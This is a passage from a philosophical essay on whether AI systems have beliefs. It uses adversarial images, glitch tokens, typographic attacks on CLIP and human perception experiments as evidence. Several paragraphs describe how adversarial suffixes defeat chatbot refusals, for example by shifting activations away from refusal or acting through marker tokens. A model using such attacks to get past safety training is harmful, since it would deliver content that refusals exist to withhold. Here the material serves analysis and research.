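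Glitch tokens make the best case for malfunction. Developers put tokens in the vocabulary so that the model can read and write them, but it can't read or write glitch tokens. A machine can be faulty from the start without any part wearing out, like a lift with a button that nobody wired up. Even so, part of the failure results from normal training, which lowers the score of a token that never comes next.

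Whether a system is malfunctioning depends on its purpose or history, so malfunction may reveal little about which goals best describe the system now. Dennett holds that we can identify an animal's beliefs only in relation to what evolution designed it to do. Bennett disagrees, pointing out that people explained one another by beliefs and wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks the relevant evidence is how the animal behaves, or would behave, in various surroundings. Suppose two companies happened to produce networks with identical weights, one for naming animals and the other for detecting textures. Both would answer "gibbon" when shown the altered panda, and perhaps only the network for naming animals would be malfunctioning. But any description of goals that predicted one network's behaviour would predict the other's equally well.

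### A second pattern among the exceptions

A third possibility is that the exceptions belong to another real pattern, one best described from the design stance. In the second row of the table, half of the inputs carried a suffix that worked 95% of the time. If they all carry the same suffix, one can add a clause to the goal description that mentions no belief or goal: "but if the message contains this string, the chatbot complies". Suppose the clause takes 500 bits and determines the response. The 4,750 successful attacks are then no longer exceptions, which leaves only the 250 times the suffix failed. Those failures take 5,750 bits to record, so the total falls from 110,250 bits to 7,250.

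In real cases, even Ben-Tov and colleagues' best suffixes failed on many requests, and each suffix would need its own clause. A more general rule would cover all suffixes by describing how they move a model's activations away from refusal, but measurements by Ball and colleagues suggest it would work much better for some models than others. Rules that use a model's weights to find under-trained tokens can cover hundreds of glitch tokens at once, but many of the tokens they flag work normally.

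For images, the method for making a harmful perturbation is short, but it requires access to the network or a similar one. The network itself is an exact but very long description of its own behaviour. Gemma 2 has 2 billion weights, which take up 32 billion bits at 16 bits each. If each response takes 10 bits to record, a copy of the model is shorter than a list of its responses only when the list has more than 3.2 billion entries. The serious alternatives to a goal description are therefore short rules about mechanisms rather than the network's complete arithmetic.

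Such a rule would not replace the goal description, because each contains something that the other lacks. Suñé and Martínez adopt the principle that a pattern counts as real only if ignoring it would lose information about the data. The clause about the suffix can't be used to predict which of the other 5,000 requests the chatbot will refuse. A rule about activations can, but only after somebody computes them, whereas anyone who reads a request can usually guess whether the chatbot will refuse it. Someone with the complete weights and unlimited computing power would need neither description.

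Both also pass a test of whether a pattern has causal power. In Dennett's example, a restaurant has a sign in its window reading "Free Lunch". Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects how many come in much more predictably than changing its colour or lettering. Similarly, making a harmful request harmless usually changes a chatbot's response, and so does blocking the path by which a suffix affects the reply.

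A pattern in a system's behaviour needn't resemble the pattern inside the system that produces it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's warning against confusing the claim that descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals pick out a real pattern in behaviour with the claim that a similar pattern inside the head produces it. One can doubt the second claim without doubting the first. So the discovery that a few marker tokens largely determine whether a suffix works doesn't show that the model never had a pattern of refusing harmful requests. Whether that pattern is enough for the model to have beliefs and goals is a further question.

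GoogLeNet's answer "gibbon" for the altered panda photograph is an exception if we describe the network as naming the animal, but it fits the pattern if we describe the network as responding to a texture common in photographs of gibbons and the static contains that texture. Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no fact about which program it is really running. The two descriptions of GoogLeNet differ more than that, because they predict different labels for a photograph of a gibbon with the texture removed, though they would nearly always predict the same label for an ordinary photograph. Someone checking for altered pictures therefore has reason to look for textures, unlike someone sorting holiday pictures.

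## Competence and performance in comparing human and machine failures

Someone who describes GoogLeNet as naming animals could excuse its answer "gibbon" for an altered picture of a panda as a slip, like that of a passenger who knows the way but says "left" while pointing right. Perhaps GoogLeNet can recognise the panda in the altered picture, but something kept it from giving the right answer. In linguists' terms, this would be a failure of performance rather than competence, and psychologists have found ways to check such claims.

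### Knowing a language and using it

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, her use of it on a particular occasion. His theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and, unlike real speakers, never forgets, gets distracted or makes errors. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know how to conjugate "swim". But an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

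Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to compare different kinds of mind. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, which didn't require them to use their hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. This revealed some understanding of gravity. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure made it more likely that he lacked the competence for grammar.

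Firestone calls for the same care when comparing people and machines. He argues that a machine's failure shows that it lacks a human competence only if the machine and the people worked under comparable limits.

### Three ways to make the comparison fair

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give machines human limits. A classifier receives exact pixel values, whereas people look at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary display. A person who still answers "panda" hasn't shown that she can ignore such a perturbation, because she couldn't see it. When researchers passed images through a model of the retina before feeding them to several networks, the perturbations that still made the networks call a cat a dog also looked doglike to people.

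Another way to make the comparison fairer is to test people under the same limits as machines. A classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, so it can't answer "coloured static" or "something like a bagel, but not a bagel". People who had to choose from the same list might give some of the same odd answers.

The remaining option is to give humans and machines each a task that suits them, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. One group of researchers found that people can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but these came from experiments on people. When another group selected patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped as sharply as people's had.

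Firestone applies the distinction between competence and performance too broadly in one example. Most networks label a cat with the skin texture of an elephant "elephant". Researchers then trained networks on pictures whose textures did not predict the label, and those networks labelled it "cat". Firestone concludes that networks could already classify by shape but hadn't needed to. Yet the new training produced different weights, so it shows what such a network can learn. Firestone himself rightly says that an English speaker who could learn Mandarin lacks competence in it until she has learned it.

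He accepts that some failures survive a fair test. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. In one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. The people and the networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight didn't explain the difference. All nine networks lacked feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones, but the result may not apply to every network without them. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue that visual reasoning may not require such connections.

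### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had already tested people under limits like those of machines. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. Five of these used abstract patterns or coloured static that a program had generated to make a network confidently assign labels such as "bagel", "pinwheel" or "robin". In nearly all the experiments, they told participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

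In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label for a picture and a random one. The second offered the machine's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. In two others, participants saw all 48 labels at once, and one of these groups only had to say what the picture was. Other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small perturbed patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surface textures.

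They mainly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was at least 81% in every experiment. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify even these images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure hides how often people disagreed with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly can expect one match. Zhou and Firestone counted everybody with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. Among blindfolded participants, about 26.4% would get two or more matches and 37.2% would get exactly one, so the measure would give

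26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
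| Say what the picture is, from 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on as many as half the pictures. Their agreement was still nearly five times chance, but it depended heavily on a few pictures, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence", which does look like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

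### Changing the choices and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using obvious features to rule out unsuitable labels. For example, one pattern that the network labelled "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" may be the only label that fits if the other three are random, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" fit about as well. The researchers tested this by showing ten patterns to two groups of 100 people, one with random alternatives to the network's label and the other with plausible ones. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when they were plausible. Chance was 25%.

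The choice of pictures also mattered. For each of ten labels, the researchers took the patterns that people had found most and least like the named object. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. In another experiment, the researchers made their own static images to fool two networks and asked people which of three showed, say, a robin. Agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

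They also tested 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks had given the same label. If networks agree because they detect something that people detect too, people should be better at picking the networks' labels for these patterns. When the alternative labels were plausible, people did slightly worse than chance. Two networks chosen at random would agree on a pattern more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person would agree only about 10% of the time.

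The network had the rival labels among its 1,000 options and still gave its own answer a share of over 99% on the ten patterns in the first of these experiments. This weakens the objection that it was unfair to choose rival labels because they look right to people. A stronger objection is that a program selected the patterns for the network's confidence, and nobody did the same for people. If each side should get a task that suits it, the matching test for people would use pictures made to mislead them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments closer to that.

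Zhou and Firestone showed that people can often see some resemblance once they have the label, but Dujmović and colleagues showed that this resemblance seldom points to that label over others. It is much easier to see a bagel in a golden blob after somebody has suggested one. The second finding matters more for deciding whether an answer makes sense in terms of beliefs, because a belief has to lead us to expect the answer before we are told it.

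Neither Zhou and Firestone nor Dujmović and colleagues tested the panda image. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with a choice of labels, and they suggest that the reason lies in the limits of human eyesight rather than in human concepts. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose, and people see these changes but disregard them. Both points seem right. But the limits of human eyesight only explain why the added noise doesn't mislead people. Attributing GoogLeNet's error to a performance limit rather than a lack of competence would require a separate explanation.

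### Masked competence in language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. To avoid assuming that a model knows anything, they define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They think researchers question whether a model's successes are genuine more readily than they question whether its failures are. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner says that critics often judge machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do.

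Millière and Rathkopf call anything that hides a competence an auxiliary factor. One example is a test that demands an extra skill. Researchers asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Judging grammar aloud is a separate skill from following it, and four-year-olds can speak fluently before they can judge sentences this way.

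A model may also need more computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal step as often as the user chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights did not change, so this is better evidence of a masked competence than the retrained networks that learned to classify by shape.

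Sometimes one process inside a network interferes with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 equals 2, first memorised answers and then developed a general method. The memorisation kept spoiling the results until further training removed it.

Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption that a real competence must work as it does in people. A network that learned a general method for adding can add, even if no person has ever added that way, whereas one that memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table. By the same reasoning, a classifier that recognised gibbons everywhere by a pattern in their fur that people can't see would be competent at the task.

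### When the excuse explains nothing

A claim about competence can become untestable if every failure is blamed on conditions that were not ideal. Suppose a boy fails every French test, and his parents blame first his nerves, then the noise and then his pen. Any of these explanations could be true, but if his parents would find an excuse for every possible result, their claim that he knows French no longer predicts anything. Similarly, if ideal conditions for GoogLeNet exclude adversarial perturbations, no adversarial example could count against its competence.

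Millière and Rathkopf guard against this with two requirements. The interfering factor must be conceptually independent of the competence, and the failure must come from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. The panda error may not meet the second requirement. If the static resembles a faint texture that helps GoogLeNet recognise real gibbons, the same machinery produces both the error and the correct answers. Failures caused by perturbations like Nakkiran's, which exploit flaws in one set of weights, are more promising candidates for performance errors.

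Whether adversarial suffixes reveal a failure of competence or only of performance depends on which competence is meant. Blocking attention from the suffix to the markers restored refusals without retraining, so the model evidently could refuse those requests. But developers also want safety training to make models resist interference, and a model that stops refusing when a suffix is added lacks that competence.

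The requirements can also be hard to apply. Language models did well on puzzles that involved copying a change from one string of letters to another, but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others attributed the drop to counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without running code. People also have to keep track of positions, so it is debatable whether counting is a separate skill from reasoning by analogy in these puzzles. The counting explanation can still be tested, because if it is right, models should recover once they can count reliably.

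Repairing a glitch token by splitting its text into different tokens can provide good evidence of a masked competence. The claim is that the model can copy the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" but can't read the single token that stands for it. For many such tokens, researchers can identify the obstacle from the weights before prompting the model. Copying the string is also a separate skill from reading that token, because the same text can be supplied as other tokens. Changing the tokens doesn't change the weights, so if the model then answers correctly, it must already have had the ability.

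Splitting a glitch token into smaller pieces to help the model must not give away the answer. Repetition is therefore a better test than spelling, because smaller pieces make spelling easier anyway. Tang and colleagues tried several splits per token, so a few of their repairs may be luck. Repeating the test with new wordings of the request would expose those. Another check would be to split a glitch token into pieces that are themselves under-trained. That repair should fail if unreadable tokens are the problem.

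If a repair passes such tests, the model could copy the string all along, but it still can't read the token. If no repair has worked, the model may be unable to copy the string in any form, or people may not have found the right pieces yet. Until somebody finds them, there is no evidence that the model has the competence.

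## Adversarial images that fool people and the argument from parity

Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture, so their participants could do well without being fooled themselves. Other researchers have used adversarial images to make people give wrong answers, with some success. If people have such weaknesses too, it may be unfair to hold them against machines. The argument from parity runs as follows:

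1. Some inputs change what people say or do without giving them a reason to change it.
2. We are nevertheless right to ascribe beliefs and goals to people.
3. Adversarial failures in machines resemble these human failures in every way that matters for ascribing beliefs and goals.
4. So adversarial failures alone do not justify refusing to ascribe beliefs and goals to machines.

The conclusion would remove an objection to the view that machines have beliefs, but it wouldn't provide positive evidence that they do. Similarly, if a man gets cramp while swimming, learning that good swimmers sometimes get it too removes one reason to think he can't swim, but it doesn't show that he can.

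Few people would dispute that humans have beliefs and goals, and a seizure set off by a flashing light shows that an input can affect people without giving them a reason. But a seizure is not much like an image classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon. Experiments that show adversarial images to people are useful because they look for human mistakes of that kind.

### Spider or snake

Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on transfer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed perturbations to fool ten image classifiers at once, because such perturbations are more likely to fool a classifier they weren't designed for. They also added a first layer to each classifier that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

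The researchers showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "spider" or "snake". The perturbations moved pixel values by 32 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. People can see a change of that size, but someone with time to look would generally still name the right animal.

Any clutter might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also made control pictures by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbations kept their general appearance but almost never fooled the classifiers. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed the results and put the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat-and-dog task, only 22 of 35 people did worse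 with the adversarial pictures than with the controls.

In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the answer the perturbation favoured more often than chance, although the bias was statistically significant only for their quicker responses. This result is harder to explain by clutter, which would give people no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other.

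The time limit seems to matter a great deal. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time may use the brain's feedback connections, which the classifiers lacked. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down controls. They concede that perturbations this large may have hidden important parts of the animals.

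### Which omelette looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore tried much smaller changes. In each of three experiments, they showed nearly 400 people pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, both copies might show an omelette, one altered to make classifiers favour "cat" and the other to make them favour "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People who just picked the clearer copy would have given the same answer to both questions.

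When no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps, people's choice of copy matched the classifiers' 52% of the time. A classifier that the researchers had not used to make the pictures matched them 85.3% of the time. If we assume, as a simplification, that the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were coin tosses, it would have determined 4% of people's choices (4% plus half of the other 96% is 52%) and about 71% of the classifier's. The effect on people grew with the size of the change, but averaged only 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across changes of 2 to 16 steps.

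An effect this small can be statistically reliable with nearly 400 participants, but it doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. People made relatively few errors when they had to classify a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 steps. A shopper who has to choose between two identical jars of jam may tend to take the one on the right without believing that it contains better jam.

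The participants may also have had a reason for their choices. They were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and one copy may have looked very slightly more like one. In a further experiment, people tended to prefer pictures whose perturbations contained stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). If they were picking up faint shapes, some of their apparent errors may have been correct answers to the question they were asked.

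### Pictures that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects. They designed their perturbations with adversarially trained classifiers, then showed the pictures to 119 people online for a fifth of a second each. Participants chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab.

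The researchers measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change to each of the 150,528 pixel values, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their usual upper limit was 30. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people recognise. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move every pixel value by

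30 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.077

That is about 20 steps out of 255, compared with roughly one step in the panda picture.

At this size, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so these results don't depend on the extremely brief glimpses that Elsayed and colleagues used.

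The participants may have had a good reason for their answers, which would weaken what looks like the best evidence for parity. Perturbations from adversarially trained classifiers tend to contain shapes and textures that people recognise. If a picture of a dog has visible features of a crab, "crab" is a sensible answer. Similarly, somebody who repaints a speed limit sign from 30 to 50 misleads drivers without exploiting any flaw in their eyesight, and the drivers' beliefs about the limit explain why they speed up.

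Elsayed and colleagues discuss the same difficulty. Their participants would generally give the right answer with more time, so they could say that the images had fooled them. They point out that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of correctness than people's own labels. If the standard is what was originally photographed, people who call the altered dog a crab are mistaken, but if the standard is the human label, the image may now count as a crab and they are right.

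People disagree about what some pictures show. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses pictures on the borders between networks' categories to reveal and manipulate differences in what people see. Changing a person's answer on such a picture is a much weaker result than changing it on a clear photograph.

### Machines that treat noise as a familiar object

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained classifiers divide up pictures as people do, as the success of Gaziv and colleagues might suggest. They used 1,008 computer-generated pictures, each designed to make two such classifiers disagree confidently, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit.

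Each of the four classifiers that the researchers used to make the pictures matched an individual's choice only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The average for the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one classifier in the pair agreed with her and the other didn't. The results still show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers provide better evidence because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while one person agreed with another 81.3% of the time. Evidently, a picture made with a classifier can change people's answer from "dog" to "crab" even if the classifier doesn't share the rest of their categories.

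Differences also appear when researchers look for large changes that a network ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. People have metamers too. For example, a screen can match the yellow of a lemon with a mixture of red and green light that affects the eye in the same way.

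The researchers made a metamer for a network by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those for a real photograph. The activations in all later layers then nearly matched too, and the network gave both pictures the same label. Groups of about 20 people tried to place the metamers in one of 16 categories. They usually chose correctly when the match was in an early layer, but when it was in one of the last layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance for all ten standard networks in the main tests, and many of the pictures looked like noise.

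Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. People had the same difficulty with sounds that speech-recognition networks treated as spoken words. Other networks also tended to fail on metamers that people couldn't recognise. This means many of these errors come from the peculiarities of individual networks.

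These results count against the claim that machine failures resemble human ones in every relevant way. The network mistook noise for an object, whereas the participants who saw no object in it made no obvious mistake. If a person with normal eyesight confidently called static a dog, we would want to know what was wrong with her. None of the experiments described here produced that response in people, but in none of them did researchers search for it with the access they have to a network.

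### Attacking a brain with access to its wiring

Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their colleagues had to use other networks as imperfect guides to the human brain. People might be much easier to fool if somebody could calculate gradients for their brains directly, as an attacker can for GoogLeNet.

This can't fully explain the difference in the omelette experiment, because the classifier that gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time also wasn't used to design the pictures. But it probably resembled the classifiers that were used more than a human brain does. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes makes mistakes on ordinary noisy pictures. It gives some reason to expect that humans have adversarial examples, but not that the same ones will fool both humans and machines.

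Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have metamers specific to one individual, which nobody can find without access to that person's brain. They reply that certain changes in training and design reduced such peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them. This is a good argument against the claim that they are inevitable, but it doesn't show that people lack them. *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by people's perceptual feedback, which may be a way to look for them without measuring anyone's neural activity.

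*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to an attack with access to the brain's wiring. The researchers recorded from small groups of sites, typically ten, in the highest visual area of monkeys' object-recognition pathway. Overnight, they fitted a network to each group's responses and used it to design changes to new pictures. The next day, they showed the altered pictures to the same monkey. Across three monkeys, these nearly invisible changes strongly raised the activity of the chosen sites. One site that normally produced between 54 and 294 electrical pulses per second averaged 514 for the altered pictures. In tests with more varied targets, the intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes.

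So a brain can react strongly to a tiny change in a picture when the change has been designed for that brain. However, the monkeys only had to look at a screen, and the researchers measured their neurons rather than how they interpreted the pictures. Later processing might correct the disturbance before it affects a judgement. The researchers' model also predicted that no single change would work on every picture, whereas some adversarial suffixes work on many requests. Nobody yet knows how easily an attacker with full access to a person's brain could fool that person.

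### Illusions and second looks

Ordinary illusions show that people's perception can resist correction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The line with inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. The illusion is better evidence of a persistent flaw in people than errors made after a brief glimpse, because it is reliable and lasts as long as they look.

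Elsayed and colleagues note that illusions generally don't resemble small changes to natural photographs. Anybody can see the arrowheads, whereas the change to the panda is invisible. Illusions also affect judgement differently. A viewer who has measured the lines correctly believes that they are equal, even though they still look unequal to her. She acts on that belief, so if someone asks her to cut a piece of string to the length of each line, she will cut two equal pieces.

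According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggest that image networks capture what things look like but can't distinguish this from what they really are. Even if "gibbon" describes how the altered panda looks to GoogLeNet, the network makes no separate judgement about what the animal is that could overrule the first.

A chatbot is a closer comparison. Zhao and colleagues found signs that some models still register a request as harmful when an adversarial suffix makes them comply. If that measurement reflects something like a belief, the model resembles the viewer in one respect, but its belief fails to control what it does. An experimenter could remove the suffix, show the model its own reply and ask whether it should have given that reply. If the model said no, and then refused when the suffix appeared again, it would have done something like what the viewer does by measuring the lines.

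People can't correct every influence either. They will probably never notice one that shifts their choices between two pictures of omelettes by a few percentage points. But those choices were arbitrary, and people could still say that both pictures showed omelettes.

### How much parity there is

The experiments support the premise that people respond to features of pictures without knowing it, but not the premise that machine failures resemble human ones in every relevant way. Small changes to the pictures moved people's answers by a few percentage points but often changed classifiers' answers completely. People's answers changed as dramatically only when the pictures had changed much more and probably contained something people could see. Researchers haven't yet shown that an almost invisible change can reliably alter a person's considered judgement about a clear photograph.

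If a single response without a reason disqualified a system from having beliefs, people would be disqualified too, since adversarial images can also fool them. This argument is much weaker against a critic who says that image classifiers fail too often, are fooled by changes that are too small, and can't correct themselves.

The argument from parity assumes that we are right to ascribe beliefs to people, and we justify this by how much else those beliefs explain, as with the cook who misread "tsp". A chatbot does many more things that beliefs might explain than an image classifier like GoogLeNet does, so the argument defends ascribing beliefs to a chatbot more strongly than ascribing them to a classifier.

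The argument from parity can also work in the opposite direction. If GoogLeNet did not believe that the panda was a gibbon, we can doubt whether the people in these experiments believed their answers. A participant who saw an aeroplane and had to press "cat" or "dog" need not have believed that it was either. Someone who pressed "snake" after seeing an image for 63 milliseconds may have had a fleeting belief, or only a readiness to press one button. If she had no such belief at that moment, that would not cast doubt on her beliefs about snakes the rest of the time.

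## Which explanations predicted the behaviour in advance

We are justified in ascribing beliefs to people partly because those beliefs help us predict what they will do. Explanations of machine failures should pass the same test. Many explanations of adversarial images, suffixes and glitch tokens sound convincing, but researchers came up with most of them after seeing the failure, when it is easy to find something that fits.

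### Four grades of prediction

Suppose a woman's car fails to start on some mornings, and she blames the damp. Her explanation could earn any of four grades:

1. A story is an explanation told afterwards, with no new prediction tested. The car fails, she notices that the morning is damp, and she blames the damp.
2. A fit is a statistical match with data already collected. She goes through last year's diary and finds that the car failed on most damp mornings and few dry ones.
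3. A forecast is a correct prediction about cases nobody has seen yet. She uses the damp to say which mornings next month the car will fail, and she is usually right.
4. A new effect is a phenomenon or an intervention that somebody derives from the explanation and then observes. She reasons that water is getting into the ignition leads, sprays them on a dry morning, and the car fails.

If the pattern in the diary is a coincidence, next month's forecast will probably fail. But damp mornings also tend to be cold, so even an accurate forecast doesn't show that damp is the cause. Spraying the leads with water on a warm, dry morning is a much better test of that.

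The grades measure how well people have tested an explanation, not how much it explains, so even a correct explanation remains a story if nobody tests it. A forecast also has to beat what anyone would have guessed without the explanation. Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay where it is fails this test, because anyone would guess that a lectern will stay put.

### A baseball and a shark

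In GoogLeNet, the network that mislabelled the panda, researchers also found the mechanism behind a failure before they found the failure itself. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) maps what the network responds to. The researchers gave the network a million training photographs and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program arranged these on a flat map with similar activations close together, divided the map into squares and averaged the activations in each square. It then generated a picture to represent each average and estimated which labels the average supported.

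The researchers used the map to compare similar labels, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark". Some activations that supported "great white shark" also supported "baseball". They seemed to respond to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should push the network towards the shark label. A small baseball did change the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

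Carter and colleagues found other pairs in the same way. The network seemed to use some of the same activations for a scuba diver's air tank and a steam locomotive. For each pair of labels shown, they tried ten patches on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended label about two times in five, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether covering part of the whale was enough to change the label.

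This earns the highest grade, because the map revealed the patches before anybody knew to look for them. One part of the account does less well, because the researchers came up with it after seeing the result. A picture of noodles was less effective at turning "frying pan" into "wok", and they attributed this to the noodles being closer to the middle of the map. The researchers also warn that some comparisons revealed no such patches and that they tested only one network, so the success rate describes favourable examples.

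Someone who assumed that GoogLeNet names what is in the picture would have expected "grey whale" or perhaps "baseball", and would have had no reason to expect a shark.

### A word stuck to an object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. They found single units that responded to the same subject in several forms, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This suggests that a word written on an object could change the label CLIP gives the object.

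The article's contribution notes suggest that the idea for the attack came before the test. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify pictures, he proposed attacking it with misleading words, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that such attacks worked. This prediction followed easily from the discovery that text affects the label, so it was less surprising than the baseball one.

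The team tested it with handwritten labels on household objects, then with text that a program printed eight times on each of 1,000 photographs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that "trash" changed the model's label to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and a string of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The researchers had chosen these strings by looking at what text the units responded to. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

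The word "shark" produced the label "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, but the team found that word by trying out the names of the labels. Its success therefore shows that the attack works, but not that knowledge of the units helps to choose a word. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that text in an image can still mislead CLIP models.

Explanations by beliefs and goals predict CLIP's behaviour better here than with the baseball. "Meow" was not one of the labels CLIP could choose, so its effect depended on the word's meaning. Someone who described CLIP as believing the text it reads could have predicted which answer "meow" would favour. She could also have predicted that words in scripts CLIP can't read would have little effect. She couldn't easily explain why the word should outweigh a plainly visible dog. Part of the reason may be that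 CLIP had to choose from a fixed list, which offered "piggy bank" but not "a dog with dollar signs printed on it". Better-worded options greatly reduce these errors.

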